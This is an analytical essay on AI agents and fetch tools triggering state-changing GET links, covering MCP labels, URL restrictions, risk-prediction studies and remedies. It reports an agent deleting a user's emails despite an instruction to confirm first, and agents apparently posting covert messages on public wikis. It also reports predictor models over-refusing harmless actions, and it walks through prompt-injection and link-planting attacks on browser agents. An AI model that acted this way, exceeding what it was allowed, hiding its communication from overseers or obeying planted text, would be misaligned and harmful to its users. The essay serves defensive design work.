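| What clients assume if nobody has thought about it | Opening a link changes nothing | The tool may change or destroy something |
| What the standard requires | The owner must refuse unsafe actions on GET | The application must not trust a label from an untrusted server |

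MCP's default is more cautious than HTTP's. If a developer forgets to label a harmless tool as read-only, the user sees an unnecessary dialog. A developer who doesn't think about HTTP methods may let any program that follows links trigger a deletion.

The cautious default produces a lot of dialogs, though, because many tools have no labels. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, picked 400 locally installed servers at random from MCP's official registry. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no labels. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers on the internet and found at least one label on 74.0%. One publisher supplied 45% of all the tools collected and had labelled every one. Without that publisher, the labelled share falls to 52.8%, which is closer to the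 41.2% in Afsar's sample.

Nobody checked whether the labels were true. Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, and Afsar avoided any with side effects. At least 26% of the tools in the larger collection, excluding those from the dominant publisher, were labelled read-only, but it isn't known how many of those labels were accurate. A label can become false by accident, for instance if a developer adds a feature to a tool and forgets to update its description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) therefore advises applications not to trust a tool's description by default, and to isolate tools whose behaviour is uncertain.

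The read-only label suits a tool whose developer also controls the system it acts on. GitHub, for example, offers a read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on, and it can tell which of its own operations change a repository. The developer of a general fetch tool can't tell what a call will change, because that depends on which site the model opens.

OpenAI's *Define tools*, its guide for plugin developers, allows a read-only label "only when the tool cannot change state". Read literally, that excludes every tool that can open any web address, because some GET requests change state. Developers can't leave the question open, however. In *MCP submission blocked*, a developer on OpenAI's forum describes a submission form that requires a true-or-false answer and a justification for every tool. Answering "true" for a fetch tool will be wrong for some sites, but answering "false" may make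 ChatGPT ask for confirmation before it reads a weather forecast.

### What a GET-only limit prevents

Tools limited to GET requests are effectively read-only on most of the web. Opening a news article, manual or product page doesn't change anything important. An assistant that reads public pages to answer questions will probably encounter far fewer state-changing GETs than the researchers who looked for them while signed in.

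A fetch without cookies also can't use anyone's login, so a model that opens Maria's delete link from an old email gets only the sign-in page.

Blocking every method intended to change state also stops most actions, about nine in ten by the estimates for popular sites. It makes confirmation pages much more reliable too, because a tool that sends only GET can't submit a POST form. The self-submitting forms that some mail scanners trigger would do nothing in such a tool, even if it ran the script.

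Suppose a site offers 200 actions, of which 20 use GET, and 18 of those 20 need a login. A tool that sends only GET requests and isn't logged in can trigger two of the 200, or 1%. The GET-only limit is also simple for a developer to state and for a network filter to apply, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A model that has read malicious instructions may try to send a POST request, but a properly built filter will block it.

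### What it leaves open

The two remaining actions might be confirming and cancelling a subscription. They would be a small part of what the site can do, but every newsletter contains a cancellation link.

Suppose Maria's assistant can read her mail and fetch web pages. She asks it whether anything in her inbox needs her attention. It finds an invitation to a project, a newsletter and a request to approve a colleague's expenses, and it opens the links in all three to learn what they are about. The fetch tool has no cookies, but it doesn't need them because each link contains a token. If the sites act on GET, Maria has now joined the project, unsubscribed from the newsletter and approved the expenses, although she asked for none of this and the assistant sent only GET requests. If the inbox had also held a one-time login link, the assistant would have used it up.

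Some sites let anyone make changes, such as voting in a poll, without a login or a token. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, September 2026) discusses a report that OpenAI's agents had posted messages on public wikis that accepted edits by GET, despite a limit apparently based on the assumption that GET can't update data.

A model that composes its own URLs could also put a form's values into a URL, and a few sites would accept the resulting GET request in place of the POST. The cases that Khodayari and Pellegrino confirmed required a user to be logged in, so a fetch without cookies couldn't have reproduced them, but a public form can have the same fault.

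Developers of fetch tools have worried more about a different weakness of GET, which is that an address can carry data out. If a malicious page gets a model to put a private document's title into an address on the attacker's site, the attacker can read the title in the server's log. *Require confirmation for fetch tool* (Irwin) changed the code editor Zed for this reason. Zed's fetch tool used to run without asking, and now the user has to approve each address first. Approval could also stop a request that would delete a project, if the user notices the word "delete" in the path. It wouldn't help with an address like `/p?a=3&x=7`, which doesn't show what the request does.

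### Two rules against leaks, applied to dangerous links

OpenAI and Anthropic have each restricted which URLs their tools may open automatically. Both companies wanted to stop data from leaking through those URLs. Neither describes its rule as protection against links that change data, though the rules might provide some.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes checking links against an index of public addresses. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations builds the index from public web pages. If the exact address is in the index, the agent may load the page automatically, since an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before the link opens. The company decided against relying on a list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted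 site may redirect to an untrusted one. It was also concerned that frequent false alarms would teach people to click through warnings without thinking.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* allows only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in the user's messages, in results from tools that run on the customer's side, and in earlier search or fetch results. The tool won't open an address that the model made up. Willison (2026) reported in July 2026, in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, that Anthropic had tightened this rule and the tool no longer follows links inside the pages it has fetched.

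The examples here are inferred from the wording of these rules and have not been tested. The first is a private link, `/confirm/h3Ny7RwE2s`, which confirms Maria's newsletter subscription. The server generated the token for her and sent it only to her, so OpenAI's crawler should never have seen the address, and the agent therefore can't open it automatically. Maria may get a warning that the link isn't verified and might contain information from her conversation. If she recognises tracker.example, she may well continue, since the warning is about leaks and doesn't mention that opening the link would confirm a subscription. The check would also fail if somebody had published the email, as some mailing-list archives do, because the crawler could then have found the link.

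Anthropic's rule would allow the same link if Maria had pasted the email into the conversation or a mail tool on the customer's side had returned it. The rule adds little to the protection the token already provides here. A model can't guess a long random token, so it must see the link before opening it, and an email in the conversation is a permitted source. When the tool first appeared, Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, pointed out that user messages and tool results often include text from people the user has no reason to trust. Once Maria's emails enter the conversation, anyone who can email her can supply a link the model is allowed to open.

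By contrast, the agent may open a state-changing link without a warning if the link is public. For example, a noticeboard at board.example might let anyone remove notice 12 by opening `/notices/12/delete`. OpenAI's crawler could have recorded that address when it read the noticeboard, which would let the agent open it without a warning. If the crawler had also opened the link, notice 12 would already be gone and the agent's request would do no further damage. A link that casts a vote or restores an old version of a page would take effect again when the agent opened it.

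Anthropic's original rule would have let the model open the delete link after fetching the noticeboard, but the tightened rule prevents this unless the user supplied the link's address or a search returned it.

| Link | OpenAI's index check | Anthropic's rule since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private confirmation link in an email that Maria pasted | Probably blocks automatic opening | Allows it |
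| Public "Delete" link on a page the tool has fetched | Probably allows it | Blocks it |
| The same "Delete" link, pasted by Maria | Probably allows it | Allows it |
| Address that the model made up | Blocks automatic opening, unless the address is in the index | Blocks it |

A tool that applied both rules would block the first two links and allow the third only because Maria had supplied it herself. It would also block many harmless pages, such as a document a colleague had shared with her through a private link.

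A fetch tool could answer only from copies of pages that a crawler had already stored. It would then send the site nothing, so it couldn't change anything there. Some existing tools reuse stored pages some of the time. Anthropic caches the results of fetches, and Chen and colleagues found that several companies' services answered one user from a page they had fetched for another. But when those services have no copy, they send a GET to the site, and they won't have a copy for a link with a token unique to each recipient.

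## What the earlier cases predict for agents that follow links

A site that deletes, confirms or unsubscribes on GET will do so for an AI agent just as it does for a prefetcher or a mail scanner. The harm those older programs did depended mainly on whether they had the user's login and how they got their links. Agents differ from them on both points, which leads to predictions that could be tested against server logs.

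### Five points of comparison

The table separates a plain fetch tool from a mail-reading assistant, a model that has a fetch tool and can read someone's inbox.

| Program | Carries the user's login? | Who picks the link? | Understands labels? | Presses buttons? | Can an attacker plant links? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefetcher | Yes, within a site | The site's rules or the browser | No | No | Only on sites where visitors can post links |
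| Mail scanner | No | The sender of the email | Hardly | Rarely | Yes, by email |
| Fetch tool | Usually no | The model or the user | Yes | No | Yes, on pages the model reads |
| Mail-reading assistant | Usually no | The model, from links that senders supply | Yes | No | Yes, by email |
| Browser agent | Often | The model | Yes | Yes | Yes, on pages and in emails |

Like mail scanners, fetch tools and mail-reading assistants usually lack Maria's cookies, so they should cause the same accidents through links that contain tokens: used-up login links, false confirmations and lost subscriptions. Browser agents that run where the user is signed in should also repeat the deletions of 2005. Where they run varies by product. Of the agents that Ukani and colleagues tested, Claude for Chrome is an extension in an existing browser, while Google's Project Mariner runs in the cloud. The prediction about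 browser agents would be wrong if agents with and without the login made about as many changes on the same sites.

Google's accelerator often opened a link because the pointer was over it, and a scanner opens a link because it is in the email. A model usually opens a link because it looks useful for the task. Agents should therefore set off far fewer actions per page than a prefetcher with the same login. The number should also depend on the task, and be lower when Maria asks for a meeting date than when she asks what in her inbox needs attention. These predictions are wrong if agents open delete links about as often as any other link, whatever the task.

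Because AI agents can read link text, accidents should become rarer on links marked "Delete", and a larger share should come from links whose text hides the effect, such as a "View request" link that approves the request. A tester could check this by giving agents a page with pairs of links that do the same thing, one labeled clearly and the other vaguely. If agents opened both equally often, reading the labels would not be preventing accidents.

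Confirmation pages should still work against fetch tools, which can't submit a form, but less well against browser agents, which can press the button. The second prediction would be less plausible if logs showed that browser agents reached many confirmation pages during other work but almost never pressed the button.

An attacker could always choose which links a scanner opened, but the scanner didn't have the recipient's session. A browser agent can open the attacker's link with Maria's cookies, which allows cross-site request forgery without Maria clicking anything. Planted links are therefore likely to cause serious harm even if accidents stay rare, unless agents reliably ignore links that strangers suggest.

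An experiment by Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, suggests that a weak model will act on text planted in a web page's preview. They asked a model to summarise a page while the software around it automatically loaded the preview. The planted text led the model to send private data to an attacker's server in about 89% of 480 runs. The model was a version of Qwen2.5 small enough to run locally, with almost no protective instructions, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to commercial products.

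### One inbox, five links

Maria's inbox contains five unread emails:

- A colleague has sent her a link to a news article.
- forum.example has sent the one-time login link she asked for.
- A newsletter contains an unsubscribe link that acts on GET.
- A shop asks her to confirm a sign-up, and its link leads to a confirmation page with a button.
- Another colleague asks whether project 7 is finished and includes the link `/projects/7/delete` on tracker.example, where Maria is signed in.

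The next table shows what happens if a program opens all five links. The prefetcher in the table is the old kind, which sent cookies to every site. A current browser wouldn't prefetch the tracker.example link from her webmail, because she has cookies for that site.

| Link | Old-style prefetcher | Mail scanner | Mail-reading assistant | Browser agent in Maria's browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
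| Login link | Uses it up and may log her in | Uses it up | Uses it up | Uses it up and logs her in |
| Unsubscribe link | Unsubscribes her | Unsubscribes her | Unsubscribes her | Unsubscribes her |
| Confirmation page | Nothing | Nothing, unless it submits the form | Nothing | Confirms the sign-up if it presses the button |
| "Delete project 7" | Deletes the project | Gets the sign-in page | Gets the sign-in page | Deletes the project |

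A fetch tool that can't read the inbox does nothing until Maria pastes a link into the conversation. Fetching that link then has the same effect as if the mail-reading assistant had fetched it. If the browser agent runs in a company's cloud, the login link signs in the cloud browser and fails when Maria clicks it later. Project 7 is safe in this setup unless she has also signed in to tracker.example in the cloud browser.

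Unlike a scanner, which may open every link, a model chooses which links to open. If Maria asks whether anything needs her attention, nothing in her question calls for opening the unsubscribe link. The shop's link is more relevant, since a request to confirm something is the sort of thing she asked about. Opening it with a fetch tool does no harm, but a browser agent might then press "Confirm", assuming that Maria wants the item dealt with.

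Whether the agent deletes project 7 depends on the text of the link in the colleague's email. If the text is "Delete project 7", the agent will probably leave the link alone. If the text is just "Project 7", an agent that clicks the link to find out whether the project is finished will delete the project.

### How small rates add up

Suppose again that one link in 1,000 changes something when a program opens it. If a program opens 1,000 links and the outcomes are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one changes something. The one-in-1,000 rate is hypothetical, because nobody has measured the real one. The table repeats the calculation for lower rates and other numbers of links.

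| Links opened | If 1 in 1,000 acts | If 1 in 10,000 acts | If 1 in 1,000,000 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 1.0% |

At 20 links a day, Maria's agent would open 1,000 links in 50 days. At the first column's rate, it would trigger about one action in that time, and a user might not connect a missing newsletter with the agent. If a million people used the same product at that pace, their agents would trigger about 20,000 actions a day.

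In practice, link openings aren't independent, because dangerous links cluster on certain sites. In the crawl by Khodayari and Pellegrino, the state-changing GETs came from 88 of 922 sites. Suppose one link in 1,000 is still dangerous on average, but all the dangerous links are on one site in 100, where they make up a tenth of the links. An agent that opens 100 links on each of ten randomly chosen sites then has only about a 10% chance of visiting a dangerous site (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If it does, it will set off about ten actions there. The expected number of actions is still one, but about 90% of users would have none.

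A model that reads link labels opens state-changing links less often. If it avoids nine out of ten of them, the rate falls from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 10,000, and the chance of opening at least one over 1,000 openings falls from 63% to 9.5%. This arithmetic doesn't apply to links that an attacker plants, because he chooses ones he knows will change state.

### Whether models foresee what a link will do

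To avoid a dangerous link, a model has to predict what opening it will do. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can make such predictions, using 4,939 actions from 193 websites. Trained annotators rated each action as safe, low-risk (such as logging out) or high-risk (such as deleting an account). The researchers then gave models the page and the proposed action and asked them to rate the action on the same scale.

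No general-purpose model reached an average accuracy of 60%. OpenAI's o3 caught between 26% and 51% of the high-risk actions, depending on the group of sites and on whether it worked from a screenshot or text. GPT-4o-mini caught more, between 56% and 80%. After training on the researchers' data, a small model reached 80% accuracy and caught 76% of the high-risk actions.

Those models are old, and current ones probably do better, but the ratings would still make the results hard to apply to links. Zheng and colleagues give "clicking links to navigate between pages" as an example of a safe action, and they counted as safe every control that the annotators left unmarked. An annotator who didn't realise that a "View request" link approved the request would have left it unmarked, and a model that made the same mistake would have been scored as correct.

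The models also tended to base their risk ratings on a control's wording. Some rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although pressing it may only open the next page. A model that relies on wording would also rate a harmful link as low-risk if its label sounded harmless.

Some agents follow fixed rules instead. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tries several routes through a site and goes back when one fails. Before a click, it treats some buttons as potentially destructive and links as "typically safe". After the click, it checks which requests the browser sent, and takes a GET as a sign that nothing was destroyed. The paper lists deleting items and logging out as destructive, but many sites put both behind plain links. The delete link on tracker.example would pass both checks.

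WebOperator can also cause the same damage more than once. It refreshes a page to check whether it can return to it, and it may open the page's address again to go back. If the address is `/vote/12` and the site counts every request, each refresh or revisit adds another vote.

More recent systems use a model to predict the result of an action before an agent takes it. One of them, *SafePred* (2026), made an agent safer when a strong commercial model made the predictions. But open-weight models without special training often wrongly rated reasonable exploration as high risk. If a model made that mistake with links, Maria's agent would refuse to open harmless pages.

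*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven prediction models on office-style digital work and household tasks. Because most actions were harmless, a model could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky ones. The tests didn't include links that change state on GET, but the same problem would apply to them. If one link in 1,000 changes something, a model that labels every link harmless is right 99.9% of the time but misses every link that does. The predictions also got worse for later steps, which matters if an agent opens a page now and presses a button on it five steps later.

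A prediction helps only if the agent uses it. When consulting the predictor was optional, GPT-5.6-Terra consulted it in a quarter of the digital tasks, and Zhao and colleagues found no improvement in safety. When the software blocked any action that the predictor flagged, the model's rule-following score rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, but its task-completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2. Across the models tested, blocking also multiplied the text processed on digital tasks by about six.

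When the predictions were then replaced with irrelevant text, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, followed the rules slightly better than it had with real predictions, though it completed fewer tasks. At least part of the benefit therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent rather than from the content of the predictions.

An agent that works from screenshots has to turn "open project 7" into a position on the screen, so it can click in the wrong place even when it has understood every label. *ConClick* (2026) examined ten models on five sets of tasks and found that 64–95% of the wrong clicks landed on another control rather than on empty space. On a project list, that control could be "Delete". Different models often hit the same wrong control, so checking one model with another gives less protection than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

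None of these experiments measured how often agents open links that change state on a GET request. The results make it plausible that a current model would leave a link marked "Delete" alone during a reading task, but they give little reason to expect it to recognise a deletion link with a vague label.

### Pressing the button on a confirmation page

A confirmation page protects Maria from most scanners because they don't press buttons, but browser agents do, which is partly why people use them. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites, such as making a purchase or submitting a job application. The best model in the April 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed a third of them. Newer models probably do better, but a third is enough to show that a form and a button don't stop agents.

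To avoid placing real orders, Zhang and colleagues had people carry out each task first and identify the final request that would commit it. Their software then blocked that request when an agent sent it and let all others through to the live site. They note that blocking the final request doesn't make browsing in general free of side effects, and they excluded tasks with irreversible intermediate steps. If an agent opened a state-changing link before reaching the final form, the software wouldn't have stopped it.

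A confirmation page still offers some protection against a browser agent, because the model can read the warning. "Delete project 7 and its 40 files? This can't be undone" is much clearer than a link labelled "Project 7". An agent that reached that page while summarising the project list would have good reason not to confirm. However, the page no longer works as a mechanical barrier, so its protection depends on the model's judgement.

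That judgement can fail even when the agent is right to press the button. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that has added a warranty to the basket. Maria asked for the purchase, so the agent should press "Checkout", but it shouldn't buy the warranty. In tests on sites with one such trick, an unprotected agent fell for it in 29.5% of cases. On sites with several tricks, in 54.4% of cases it fell for at least one.

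Yang and colleagues built a defence that compares what a button would do with what the user asked for. If the two differ, the defence changes the page, for instance by removing the warranty, before letting the agent continue. This cut the rates to 4.5% and 14.7%. The defence has to infer the consequences from information available in the browser, so it might not detect a link whose effect is defined only on the server.

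A button press also becomes weaker evidence that a person chose the action. The shop that emailed Maria can't tell whether she pressed "Confirm" or her agent did while tidying her inbox.

### Documented cases

No published report seems to describe an AI assistant that accidentally deleted a record, confirmed a sign-up or unsubscribed its user by opening a link just to read it. The known cases involve planted links, deliberate actions, or programs that weren't assisting a user.

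In 2025 the security company Guardio tested Perplexity's Comet browser with traps, including the fake Walmart shop. Guardio's *Scamlexity* also describes an email made to look like it came from a bank's investment manager, with a link to a real phishing page. Comet marked the email as a task, opened the link without checking it, and helped the user with the fake login form. On another page, hidden text got Comet to press a button that downloaded a file, which the researchers had made harmless. Comet sometimes refused the fake purchase or asked the user to finish it. The tests show that an email can supply links to an agent and that a page can get the agent to press its button, but they don't measure how often either happens in ordinary use.

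In January 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published attacks on several browser agents, which it didn't name because their makers had declined to coordinate the disclosure. Its write-up, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, compares the attacks to cross-site request forgery because the agents automatically used the user's cookies while following instructions from another site.

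One attack closely matches the predictions, although researchers planted the link. They put a login link on a page and had an agent summarise the page. The agent opened the link, and that GET request logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information. If the login service had tied the link to the browser that requested it, the link wouldn't have worked in the user's browser.

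The best-known accident, in February 2026, apparently involved no such link. Summer Yue, who directs alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her inbox. Gizmodo quotes her as writing that she had told it to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her emails. TMTPost (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200.

The agents that edited public wikis used GET requests to change data, but collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which counts about 18,000 posts, describes this as deliberate. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by September, though much of it was unconfirmed and most of the new sites had no known link to any company.

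The closest match to an accident involves a crawler. PPC Land's *AI bots hammered WordPress cart pages 3.75M times in a day* reports, using figures from the web host Kinsta, that a crawler that identified itself as Anthropic's ClaudeBot sent 3.75 million add-to-cart requests in one day, about one every 23 milliseconds. All the crawlers on Kinsta's platform together sent 7.67 million. The crawler presumably sent these requests just by following links on shop pages. But it wasn't working for a user, and the reported harm was server load. Another program could also have used ClaudeBot's name.

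The scarcity of reported accidents may mean that they are rare, or that people don't notice them, for instance when a newsletter stops coming. An agent's answer may not reveal what the agent did. In the experiment by Lan and colleagues, checks on the model's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks.

On the other hand, people did notice when scanners caused the same trouble. Stockburger (2018), a mail administrator, reported on Microsoft's forum that users were losing their subscriptions to old academic mailing lists. If fetch tools were unsubscribing people on a similar scale, somebody would probably have reported it by now. The lack of such reports is some evidence against a high rate, but it can't rule out a low one.

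### Remedies for sites and for agent builders

| Remedy | Who applies it | Agent opens "Delete project 7" | Agent opens the GET unsubscribe link | Agent wrongly presses "Confirm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act only on POST, behind a confirmation page | Site | Nothing happens | Nothing happens | The action goes through |
| Let users undo actions | Site | Maria can restore the project | She can resubscribe if she notices | She can reverse it if she notices |
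| Require approval on Maria's phone | Site | Nothing happens without it | Too much trouble for a newsletter | Nothing happens without it |
| Browse without her cookies | Agent builder | The agent gets the sign-in page | The site unsubscribes her | Only actions that need no login go through |
| Allow requests to one site at a time | Agent builder | Blocked from the inbox, allowed on tracker.example | Blocked from the inbox | Allowed on the site the agent is reading |
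| Allow only listed sites | Agent builder | Deletes the project if tracker.example is listed | Unsubscribes her if the sender's site is listed | Goes through on listed sites |

Moving actions to POST is still the most useful step for a site, because it protects users from every program that only opens links. The confirmation page should also name the action and its consequences, because AI agents can read them. For deletions, tracker.example could keep a project for 30 days before erasing it, so that it could be restored whether Maria, her agent or an attacker pressed the button.

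A code sent by email is a poor safeguard against an agent that reads the user's mail, because the agent can read the code and enter it. Requiring approval on another device prevents this, as long as the agent can't operate that device. Approval takes the user extra time, so it is worth requiring for payments and permanent deletions, but not for newsletters.

Old sites change slowly, so agent builders can't rely on them to fix the problem. Stockburger asked the hosts of several mailing lists to alter their unsubscribe links. One removed the link from messages sent to his organisation, while another said it couldn't make a change. He accepted that Microsoft wasn't to blame, but wrote that his customers blamed his department. Users who lose data through an agent may also blame the company that made it.

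Trail of Bits recommends running an agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. That would have saved project 7, but it would also have kept the agent from doing anything useful in Maria's accounts unless she signed in again. Trail of Bits' longer-term proposal adapts a rule that browsers already apply to scripts. The agent's software keeps a list of the sites whose content has entered the conversation. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If it contains one site, the agent may send requests only to that site, and if it contains two or more, the agent may not send any.

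Once the agent has read Maria's webmail, this rule blocks all five links, including the news article. The rule protects against links planted on other sites, but it doesn't prevent accidents within a single site. If Maria asks the agent to summarise her project list, tracker.example is the only site on the rule's list, so the agent may open every delete link there.

Microsoft took a looser approach in an experimental feature of its Edge browser, described in *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025). By default, the agent can use only a selected list of sites, and the user can approve others. A second model checks for signs that the agent has strayed from its task. The agent asks for permission in sensitive settings such as email and banking, and it can't use saved passwords. These measures would probably interrupt an agent that went from Maria's inbox to an unfamiliar site. They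 might not interrupt one that opened a delete link on tracker.example during a task about her projects, because the site would be approved and relevant to the task.

The software around the model has to enforce whatever confirmation a builder chooses. Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was only text, which the model could fail to follow. If the software had held back each deletion until she approved it, she wouldn't have lost any emails when the model failed.

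A builder could also separate reading from acting. The agent would read in a browser without cookies and use Maria's login only when she had asked it to change something. It would ask her before opening a link with a token meant for one recipient. In the inbox example, this would protect the project, the login link and the newsletter subscription. However, many newsletters count clicks by putting a code unique to each recipient in every link, and the agent can't easily tell such a code from a token that confirms or cancels something. It would have to ask Maria about most of the articles in her newsletters, and she might soon approve the requests without reading them.
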